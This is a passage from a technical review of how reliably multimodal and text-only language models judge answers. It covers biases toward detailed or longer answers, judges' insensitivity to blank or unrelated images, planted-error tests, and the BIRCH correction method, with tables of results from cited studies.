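| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

On misleading pairs, all of these judges agreed with people less often than random guessing would. Removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points, so having the image reduces it somewhat.

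### When the judge beats a simple rule

The overall accuracy of a biased judge depends on how often detail misleads. Let m be the share of misleading pairs. If GPT-4o's two rates stay the same, its agreement with people, in per cent, is

85.3(1 − m) + 26.3m = 85.3 − 59m.

The table compares this with a rule that always takes the more detailed answer and never looks at the image.

| Misleading pairs | GPT-4o (%) | Always the more detailed answer (%) |
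|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.5 | 80 |
| 32% | 66.4 | 68 |
| 50% | 55.8 | 50 |
| 60% | 49.9 | 40 |
| 80% | 38.1 | 20 |

In MLLM-as-a-Judge, 32% of the pairs are misleading, a share low enough to make GPT-4o look fairly reliable. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until half of the rest were misleading, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. If more than about 60% of pairs were misleading, GPT-4o would do worse than chance.

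When m is 32%, always taking the more detailed answer scores 68%, higher than all eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with a plain prompt. GPT-4o picked the more detailed answer in about 82% of pairs, while people did so in only 68%. GPT-4o beats this rule only when m is above 36%, and above 54% it loses to the opposite rule of always taking the less detailed answer.

In the first section's example, the judge must be right on more than two thirds of discordant pairs to improve on model A. If the rates above also held for discordant pairs, GPT-4o would reach that accuracy only if the more detailed answer was wrong in fewer than about 32% of them. But in that case, always choosing the more detailed answer would raise accuracy more than using the judge would.

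### Preferred answers and correct answers

Applying these rates to discordant pairs is only an illustration, because the labels record which answer people preferred, not which was correct. In one pair, people preferred the longer answer, but both correctly identify a car as a Volkswagen, so the choice between them would not affect a system's accuracy. People can also prefer the less detailed answer for reasons other than correctness. In a pair about what is inside a balloon, one answer says a light gas, while the other describes the balloon at length without saying what fills it. Zou and colleagues count this as a pair that should be judged on correctness, but the longer answer's main fault is that it does not answer the question.

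The labels also contained errors, which Zou and colleagues corrected by hand before the tests. In one case, people had preferred a long answer that misplaced a flag over a short one that did not mention the flag's position.

Benchmarks with known correct answers avoid these difficulties. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs right and wrong answers to visual reasoning questions, with short reasoning in one answer and long reasoning in the other. Every pair is discordant, so if the right answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, q is the average of the judge's accuracy when the right answer is longer and its accuracy when the right answer is shorter.

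| Judge | Right answer is shorter (%) | Right answer is longer (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 47.4 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 79.4 | 56.5 |

Of these five, only Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds two thirds on average. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured long reasoning, Qwen3-VL-4B strongly favoured short reasoning, and GPT-4o slightly favoured short reasoning. A judge that prefers detailed descriptions of a photograph therefore does not necessarily prefer longer reasoning.

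Judges did far worse when the right answer had no reasoning. Given a bare correct answer and a wrong one with full reasoning, GPT-4o chose correctly 4.4% of the time, GPT-5 20.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.3%. These figures exaggerate the bias, because Chen and colleagues used only questions for which none of their models had produced correct reasoning. The judges probably could not solve many of them either, and an unexplained answer gave them no reasoning to check. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs that varied in both length and correctness, its accuracy on all pairs with unequal lengths improved somewhat, from 24.7% to 44.5%.

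A similar effect occurs when models answer multiple-choice questions about photographs. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed models a photograph of a bird and four descriptions, none of which named the species. They varied the length of the descriptions, and the long ones also mentioned more visible features.

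| Descriptions | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All long | 71.2 | 65.3 |
| All short | 62.8 | 54.5 |
| Correct one short, others long | 45.2 | 54.5 |
| Correct one long, others short | 92.8 | 80.0 |

A short description gives the model less to match with the photograph, so some loss of accuracy is reasonable. The correct description is short in both the second and third rows, so comparing them isolates the effect of the wrong options. Making the wrong options longer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 17.7 points but did not lower Claude's. Claude still gained almost 15 points over the first row when only the correct description was long.

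Atabuzzaman and colleagues also traced how the preference for long options develops inside the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 200 bird questions with a short correct option. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the four options. The early layers did not favour a long wrong option over the correct one, but from the fourteenth layer onwards the long option had the higher probability on average. Blurring the photographs strengthened the preference, which suggests that the model relies more on the text when the image is hard to read.

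### Detail and length

Informativeness bias is easy to confuse with verbosity bias because detailed answers are usually longer. Zou and colleagues calculated length bias in the same way, as the difference in the judge's agreement with people between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. GPT-4o's length bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge was 32.9, compared with an informativeness bias of 59.0.

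Zou and colleagues then matched the lengths of the answers. They told GPT-4o to lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or adding words, without adding new information, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than about five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Asking for answers of equal length, as suggested for the wordy answers in crop diagnosis, would therefore leave much of the preference for detail in place.

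The matching may even make the remaining bias look too large. It makes the less detailed answer repetitive, so a judge that penalizes repetition will choose the other answer more often. Some judges do penalize it. In Zhao and colleagues' length pairs, which add redundant text to a good answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the original in both orders 78.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5.4 and only 3.5% for MiniCPM-V4.5-8B.

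Results for text-only judges depend on how the test varies length. Soumik compared answers with padded copies and found that Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) clearly preferred the padded copies, where zero means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12). But when Soumik shortened answers, so that the longer version was more complete, all of these judges chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

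Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias in 21 text-only judges, including the same Llama and Gemini models. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Their test used ordinary chatbot replies, which differ in quality as well as length. If a judge rewards useful detail in some pairs and penalises rambling in others, these effects can cancel out in the correlation. A near-zero value therefore does not rule out a preference for padded answers, or for detailed but false answers about a photograph.

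### The judge's own answer as a reference

Since judges often answer correctly when asked directly, an obvious remedy is to use the judge's own answer as the reference, as in the first section. This works in the park example because the judge answers that no sign gives the park's name, which makes the invented name stand out as unsupported.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge as a whole, however, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. GPT-4o agreed with people more often on misleading pairs (31.8%, up from 26.3%) but less often on the others (80.7%, down from 85.3%). Because the others are more common, it lost about 3.1 correct choices on them per hundred pairs overall and gained about 1.8 on the misleading ones. At these rates, the method would help GPT-4o if more than about 46% of pairs were misleading. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, from 61.1% to 60.4%, but it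 helped both Gemini models on both benchmarks.

The losses arise because a short reference omits true details. For a question about red street signs, GPT-4o wrote a reference giving their meaning as "No Entry". One candidate correctly added that the signs stood at the start of the street, but GPT-4o rejected this as speculation because the reference did not mention it. Both candidates had explained the signs correctly, so this mistake lowers agreement with people without making the final answer wrong. If many of the losses are like this, a self-written reference may be more useful for choosing correct answers than the overall figures suggest.

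Results from text-only judging fit this explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, gave GPT-4 its own answers as references when it acted as a judge. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.9% on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. On AlpacaFarm, which records preferences between replies to open-ended instructions, its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 67.7%. Many different replies to such instructions can be good, and a judge using a single reference penalises those that do not resemble it.

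When a judge writes its own reference answer, any mistakes in it also carry over into the judging. For example, when asked which country was highlighted on a map, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B wrote "New Zealand" as its reference and then rejected the better candidate, which named both Australia and New Zealand. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that giving text-only judges their own answers increased the correlation between their judging and answering ability by an average of 0.35. The method is therefore best suited to questions the judge can answer well.

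Even a correct reference does not guarantee good scoring. In *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three text-only models compared OpenAI o1's reasoning on 40 visual puzzles with correct human reasoning. Although o1 had solved only six of the puzzles, its average scores ranged from 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10. Two of the three judges gave higher scores when they also saw o1's final choice, which was usually wrong.

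### Correcting the candidates first

BIRCH, the remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, builds the reference from the candidates themselves, so that it covers the details in dispute. It has three steps:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image, corrects errors and removes unsupported claims, with a note explaining why. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" if the exact model is not identifiable.
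2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps the valid details from both.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and picks one.

The first two steps share a single call, so BIRCH needs only one more call than ordinary judging. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, this raised the average time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. The table shows the percentage of the time each of the three methods agreed with people on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

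| Judge | Plain prompt | Own answer as reference | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

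BIRCH also improved every judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, raising GPT-4o's from 61.1% to 67.0%. The extra computation alone does not explain the gains, because having the judge caption the image first also takes an extra pass, yet it slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on both benchmarks. A caption written without seeing the candidates may omit the disputed detail, such as whether the park's name is visible.

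Unlike the self-written reference, BIRCH improved GPT-4o's choices in both groups of pairs. Agreement rose from 85.3% to 90.1% where the more detailed answer is better, and from 26.3% to 45.3% where it is worse. At these rates, if the more detailed answer were worse in half of the pairs, GPT-4o would be right on 67.7% of them, up from 55.8% without BIRCH. It would do better than always choosing the more detailed answer, or always choosing the less detailed one, if that share were anywhere between 18% and 62%.

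GPT-4o still has a considerable bias of 44.8 and still does worse than chance on misleading pairs. Sometimes the anchor is wrong. In a question about a bar chart, one candidate gave the correct figure of 5,200 million likes and the other gave 5.2 million with a longer explanation. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the anchor and then chose the wrong candidate because it matched. In other cases, the anchor is right but the judge does not follow it. For the balloon question, GPT-4o wrote in the anchor that the balloon contained a gas, probably helium, but still chose the longer answer, which left out what was inside.

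Zou and colleagues did not test returning the anchor instead of either candidate. When GPT-5 scored texts for correctness, anchors written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38, while the two sets of candidates averaged 3.10 and 3.21. Even anchors from the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. Returning the anchor would make the final comparison unnecessary, and the anchor could be right even when both candidates were wrong.

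## Judges shown a blank or unrelated image

If a judge checks an answer against a photograph, its score should fall when the photograph is replaced with a black image. *MM-JudgeBias*, a benchmark from April 2026, measures this drop in 26 judges and finds that it varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of the maximum possible drop, while GPT-5.1's fell by only 19%.

### Removing the evidence

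The benchmark has 1,804 samples, with images from 29 earlier benchmarks that cover charts, documents, medical scans and everyday scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions about the images, and 12 human reviewers rejected any that a reader could answer without seeing the image. Three other models wrote the answers. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine kinds of change to the question or the image. Each kind of change has about 200 samples.

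Five of the nine changes remove or contradict the evidence, so the score should fall. They black out the image, remove the question, do both, replace the question with an unrelated one, or replace the image with an unrelated one. The other four should not affect the score. They add a description of the image to the question, add an irrelevant image to a text-only task, flip or recolour the image, or print words from the question on the image.

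For the first five changes, the measure is the share of the possible drop that the judge makes. If y is the original score and z the score after the change, then

deviation = average of max(y − z, 0)/(y − 1).

The lowest score is 1, so a score of y can drop by at most y − 1. Suppose a judge gives "Six; two of the original eight slices are missing" a 9 with the pizza photograph and a 5 with a black image. The deviation is (9 − 5)/(9 − 1), or 0.5. It would be 1 if the second score were 1, and 0 if the second score were 9 or 10. For the four harmless changes, a second measure divides the size of the score change by the largest possible change and subtracts the result from 1. If the score moves from 9 to 7, this measure is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

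| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
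| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |
| Average of all judges and modes | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

Nearly every judge detected when an answer belonged to a different question, which requires only comparing two texts, but far fewer detected when it belonged to a different image. Training a model to judge did not solve the problem, since LLaVA-Critic-72B, a specialised judge, scored lower than several general models. Judges were mostly stable under the harmless changes, with averages between 0.84 and 0.91.

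The lowest figures may be due only to chance. The formula counts drops in score and ignores rises, so a judge whose scores vary at random still gets a deviation above 0. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had a variance of 0.5 between repeated runs. If its original scores were around 8, that variation alone would produce a deviation of about 0.06, slightly more than its deviation with a black image.

In one sample, the image shows numbers arranged along a spiral, and the question asks for a running total that resets after every 5. GPT-5.1 gave the answer, 6, full marks with both the real image and a black one. Its comments on the black image still described the numbers "in the image". In another sample, an answer adds two sums of money from a financial report. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct wrote that the substituted image showed elephants, but that this did not matter because the addition was correct.

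Judges in these tests normally have to give a number. When allowed to reply "N/A", GPT-5 mini did so for 87% of samples with neither a question nor an image, but for only 9% of those with a black image and 4% of those with an unrelated one. On the black-image samples it did score, its deviation was 0.123, compared with 0.111 without that option. A prompt that told it to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped more, raising its deviation from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated ones. The same prompt made it worse at detecting unrelated questions and made its scores less stable under harmless changes.

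*MM-JudgeBias* also briefly tests the three biases from the first section, two of them on 200 samples. Five judges differed widely in how often they kept the same choice when two answers swapped places. They had more trouble with wordiness, and some strongly preferred an answer padded with filler to the original. Judges also tended to score their own answers higher.

### Newer models and look-alike images

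Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Khanbayov and Kurban ran a related test on Gemini 3.5 Flash in August 2026. They turned each judge's score into an accept or reject verdict and counted how often the verdict changed. Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict changed in 80% of cases when the image was blank and in 64% when the image came from another question.

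The four proprietary judges in that study averaged 77% with blank images and 57% with images from another question. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that blanking an image tests whether a judge reacts to having an image, not whether it uses what the image shows. A judge could always reject answers when shown a black square and still misread every real photograph.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to blank images in one study and to unrelated images in another. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study, it changed 90% of its verdicts when the image was blank and 33% when it was mismatched. In *MM-JudgeBias*, with thinking on, its deviation was 0.556 for black images and 0.905 for unrelated ones. The difference may come partly from the choice of mismatched images, since a picture of an elephant is an obvious substitute for a financial report, whereas one bar chart can easily pass for another. The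 studies also use different measures, and a score can fall a long way without changing the verdict from accept to reject.

### Errors planted in the answers

Judges are normally given the real image and an answer that may be wrong, so a test that changes the answer and keeps the image is closer to normal use. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer questions about images and then insert one error into each of 1,253 copies of the answers. Some copies contain an invented object, such as a statue in a park that has only trees. Others change a book's position from under a table to on top of it, or the number of dogs from three to five. Human reviewers checked that each error should lower the answer's score.

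Khan and colleagues gave four judges the original and the altered answer, either one at a time for scoring or together for comparison. A judge scoring the answers separately misses an error if it gives both the same score. A judge comparing them misses the error if it does not pick the original alone, and it sees each pair in both orders. In a third method, the judge scores the altered answer with the original as a reference, and misses the error if it gives full marks. The table gives the percentage of errors missed.

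| Judge | Scored alone | Scored alone on several criteria | Compared | Compared on several criteria | Scored with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 27.8 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 24.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 21.8 |

Judges missed far fewer errors when comparing answers than when scoring them, even though the counting rules favour scoring. A judge that gave random scores from 1 to 5 would change its score 80% of the time and so appear to miss only 20% of errors, while one that picked between answers at random would miss at least half. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made results worse when judges compared answers on several criteria. When scoring an answer on its own, judges sometimes described the error in their comments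 without lowering the score.

The study also includes 473 altered answers with no real error, such as paraphrases. When scoring answers one at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its score for 58% of the answers with an error and 57% of those without. GPT-5.4 did so for 56% and 52%. A changed score is therefore weak evidence that the judge found a mistake, though real errors may still have lowered scores more often, since these figures do not separate rises from falls.

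The comparisons have a similar problem. If the study counts harmless changes the same way as errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original alone in 87% of pairs with an error and 85% of pairs without one. It may have recognised edited text or preferred the fuller of two correct answers, as well as checking the image. Running the same comparisons without the image would show how many errors it could find from the text alone.

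Training on planted errors can improve a judge. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter judge using answers whose claims about images they had altered. Its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 76.6% for the baseline judge, Flex-Judge-VL-7B.

### An edit the judge does not see

Khanbayov and Kurban's main objection is to tests that edit an image to make a false claim true, like their own test in the previous section. A low edit score on such a test can have several causes. The judge may not use the image at all, may read the original correctly but misread the edited version, or may detect the edit but rely on its expectations instead.

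Khanbayov and Kurban propose a control that uses the original image. The judge scores a correct answer and a copy with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct answer gets the higher score. The false claim is as plausible as the true one, so a judge without the image should succeed at most half the time. A detection rate above half means the judge is using the image, even if it responds poorly to edits.

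The two tests together also give an estimate of how many edits the judge misses. Let r₁ be the share of original images that it reads correctly, r₂ the share of edited images that it reads correctly, and n the share of verdicts that change when the researchers merely re-encode the image. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions,

detection rate = r₁ and edit score = r₂ − n,

so r₁ − r₂ = detection rate − edit score − n. On charts, GPT-4o had a detection rate of 0.58, an edit score of 0.27 and an n of 0.08. It therefore read 58% of the original charts correctly but only 35% of the edited ones, a difference of 23 points. The derivation assumes that a misreading of the original never matches the false claim, which cannot hold for questions with only two possible answers. Two of the four datasets are of this kind.

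In 6 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the edit score was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above one half. Khanbayov and Kurban call these false alarms, because an auditor who saw only the edit score would conclude that the judge ignores the image. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 questions about a highlighted state on a map of the United States, where the judge gave the correct answer the higher score every time but had an edit score of 0.

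Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the map changed, but the score rarely crossed the threshold between accept and reject. The judge could see the edit, but converting its scores to verdicts hid its response. Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether larger changes to a bar in a chart changed more verdicts, as they should if judges were overlooking small edits. Larger changes had no such effect for three of the four judges and only a tiny one for the fourth. A low edit score is therefore poor evidence that a judge ignores images, but the reason for the low scores remains uncertain.

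### Which findings the objection weakens

The objection applies most directly to the edit scores in the previous section. The same two judges' detection rates, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, are a better guide to how they would handle ordinary photographs. Gemini scores well above GPT-4o on both measures.

The objection that a judge may miss a subtle edit has little force against *MM-JudgeBias*, because a black square or a herd of elephants is easy to notice. GPT-5.1's deviation of 0.296 for unrelated images still shows that it will endorse an answer that the image does not support. The black-image results and the image reliance score of Zou and colleagues are open to the separate criticism that they measure a reaction to a missing image.

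Studies that plant errors in answers are not affected, because the judge sees the original image. An error that is too hard for the judge to spot in these studies, such as an invented statue or a misplaced book, will also be too hard to spot in use. The same is true of the faulty answers for blind and low-vision people in *VIABLE*, and of the detailed but false answers that GPT-4o preferred.

### Low scores and good choices

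*MM-JudgeBias* uses only pointwise scores for its main results, and a judge can do badly on those results and still choose well between answers. Two imaginary judges that each score a right and a wrong answer to the same question can illustrate this.

| | Right answer, real image | Wrong answer, real image | Right answer, black image | Wrong answer, black image | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
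| Judge 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judge 1 has the worst possible deviation because it scores every answer generously when it isn't shown the real image, but it picks the right answer when it is. Judge 2 has a perfect deviation but cannot tell the answers apart. What matters for selection is how much the image widens the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, which can't be measured from one answer's score.

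*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares how often judges reject wrong answers and right ones. With a blank image, judges became worse at telling the two apart in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition. Most judges therefore do get useful information from the image, even if many don't mark an answer down when the image is missing.

Scores can also be inaccurate and still put answers in the right order. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) calculates the range around a judge's score that is likely to contain the true score. For questions about infographics, this range covered 88% of the scale, so a single score meant very little. All three judges scored bad answers too high and excellent ones too low. If a judge gives a 3 to an answer that deserves a 2, and a 4 to one that deserves a 5, both scores are wrong but the better answer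 still ranks higher. On some tasks, judges could rank answers reasonably well although their scores were imprecise.

Neither of Khanbayov and Kurban's measures predicted how well a judge would select. For each chart, they had eight judges score one correct candidate and several incorrect ones, and selected the candidate with the highest score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest detection rate on charts, 0.21, and an edit score of 0.04. Yet it selected a wrong candidate least often, in 8% or 11% of cases, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is right. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that a judge that doesn't discriminate between candidates can still rank the correct one first. That could happen if candidates tie and the program picks the first one listed, so the result may not hold for a system that shuffles them. The dependable test is still q, measured with the real image and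 the answers in random order.

### What a judge can check without the image

A judge that receives only text can check whether an answer addresses the question, contradicts itself, calculates correctly and agrees with general knowledge. For the financial report in *MM-JudgeBias*, it could confirm that $55,140 and $3,750 add up to $58,890, but not that the report contains those two amounts. A caption lets the judge check more, within the limits already seen in the crop disease system. Sometimes the question already gives the information a caption would, as in a geometry problem that states every measurement in words.

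Khanbayov and Kurban found by accident that judges can detect errors without the image when the text gives them away. In the first version of their map questions, the text named the highlighted state and the false answer gave the wrong capital. Judges without the image found nearly every error because they knew the capitals. Removing the state's name from the answer did not help, since the question still named it. Removing it from the question as well was not enough, because the false capital was seldom among the question's four options, so a judge could rule it out. After the researchers fixed these problems, judges without the image found between 36% and 64% of the errors, which is consistent with guessing on 22 questions.

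The cost of leaving out the image therefore depends on how often the text gives the wrong answer away. Let t be the share of discordant pairs in which it does. If a text-only judge gets all of those right and is right on a share g of the others, then

q = t + (1 − t)g.

If the judge can only guess in the remaining cases, g is one half and q is (1 + t)/2, so t must be above one third for q to pass the two-thirds threshold in the first section's example. But g can easily be lower than one half, because a judge that cannot see the pizza may prefer the wrong answer, "Six; two of the original eight slices are missing", for its explanation. If t is one third and g is 0.4, q falls to 0.6, and always using model A's answer would be more accurate.

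A judge loses little without the image when the text is usually enough to decide. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compares judges that decide whether a reply is safe, using macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Without a reference answer, removing the image lowered Gemini 3's score from 0.68 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.67 to 0.61. With a reference, Gemini 3's score fell from 0.73 to 0.70 and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.66. A judge can often recognise a harmful reply from its wording, but it needs the image to choose between "six" and "eight" as answers to a counting question about a pizza.

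## Choosing between two answers without images

The text of a mathematics problem contains everything a judge needs, so a judge choosing between two solutions cannot go wrong by misreading an image. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of such judges, using open models that newer ones have since replaced. With the most helpful judge, the chosen answers were correct 0.9 percentage points more often, on average, than those of the better of the two answering models.

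### Two solutions to a mathematics problem

Eight models, ranging from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote step-by-step solutions to 3,089 problems from GSM8K, the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT, and the two hardest levels of the competition set MATH. Stephan and colleagues paired the models in all 36 possible ways, including each model with itself, and had every model judge every pairing. They gave the judge the problem and both solutions, in both orders, but no reference answer. The judge then gave one of four verdicts: only the first is right, only the second is, both are, or neither is.

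The table shows how often the four largest judges identified the right answer in discordant pairs, in per cent.

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.9 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.2 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 57.1 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3 | 44.4 | 41.8 |

The judge has four possible verdicts, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, not 50%. A verdict that both answers are right is marked wrong, although a program could then pick one at random and be right half the time. The figures are therefore lower limits for q.

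Even so, the judges added little. The 0.9-point gain came from Qwen 2.5 14B. Llama's average gain was 0.3 points, and Stephan and colleagues report none for the other two. They plot the results for individual pairings in a histogram but do not count how many pairings beat the better model. The histogram is roughly bell-shaped around an average close to zero, so judging probably lowered accuracy for almost as many pairings as it raised.

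In another experiment, the judge solved the problem itself, and a majority vote was taken among its answer and the two candidates. On average, the vote was at least as accurate as the judge's choice for all four judges, and clearly more accurate for the two Qwen models. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 95.1% of the GSM8K problems but identified the right answer in only 64.1% of the discordant pairs. Part of that difference arises because problems that divide two models are harder than average. The vote made use of the model's ability to solve problems and required no more calls than judging.

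### A judge that follows the stronger model

The judge's success on discordant pairs depended heavily on which model was right. The table shows some of the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The last column counts judgments, and each pair was judged in both orders.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Problems | Right answer identified (%) | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6 | 1,655 |
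| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | AQUA-RAT | 62.5 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 42.3 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5 | 62 |

Across all the pairings, the further the model with the right answer was ahead of the other in overall accuracy, the more often the judge chose its answer. Some of these groups are tiny, however. When only the weaker model was right, the judge usually did not choose its answer.

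Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers that predicted a judge's verdict from the words or grammatical patterns in the two solutions with about 70% to 75% accuracy. Always predicting "both are right" would have been correct about half the time. This result does not show that the judge ignored the reasoning, because a solution's wording can also indicate how hard the problem was or which model wrote it, and both are related to correctness.

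There are other possible explanations. A problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak model gets right is likely to be deceptive, so the judge may make the same mistake as the strong model. In multiple-choice questions, a weak model can also pick the right letter after faulty reasoning, which a careful judge might reject. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used for self-preference could help distinguish these explanations. If the judge rejected the weak model's right answer just as often when the wrong answer came from another weak model, the strong model's style would not be the cause.

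A judge that always picks the stronger model's answer cannot do better than that model. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B was right and Qwen 2.5 14B wrong on only about 10 of the 1,319 problems, while the reverse was true of about 750. A judge would have to choose correctly on nearly 99% of the problems that only one model got right to match Qwen, and a perfect judge would beat Qwen by less than a percentage point. Closely matched candidates leave more room for improvement, but then the judge has no stronger model to follow. When both MATH solutions came from Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama identified the right one in 49.5% of judgments.

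The same tendency makes judges good at comparing models' overall accuracy. All the large judges consistently chose more answers from the more accurate model, and the judges with seven to nine billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairings. Someone without labelled test questions could therefore use a judge to identify the more accurate model and then always use that model's answers.

### Choosing among a model's own samples

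When all the candidate answers come from one model, the judge is no longer choosing between a stronger model and a weaker one. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, tested this case on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Three models each produced four answers per question in each of four ways: repeating the English question, paraphrasing it, using human translations into several languages, and using machine translations into several languages. Each model then compared its own answers in pairs, in both orders, and chose the answer with the most wins.

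The judge did worse than a majority vote in all 12 combinations of model and method. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the human translations.

| Model | Judge | Vote | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 39.3 | 50.2 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 60.7 | 62.3 | 76.6 |

The third model, trained to reason at length, lost at most 1.6 points with any of the four methods. LLaMA3.1-70B lost the most, 10.9 points on the human translations.

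Gao and colleagues attribute the poor choices partly to a preference for widely used languages. Qwen2.5-72B chose the English answer 42.3% of the time when it was right and 39.3% when it was wrong, but chose the Thai answer only 7.4% and 6.2% of the time. LLaMA3.1-70B even chose the Swahili answer more often when it was wrong (15.0%) than when it was right (10.8%). These figures may understate how much correctness affects the judges' choices. A question that a model answers correctly in Swahili is probably easy, so the answers in other languages are often right too, and a judge that chooses one of them is also correct. Counting only questions with both right and wrong answers would avoid this problem.

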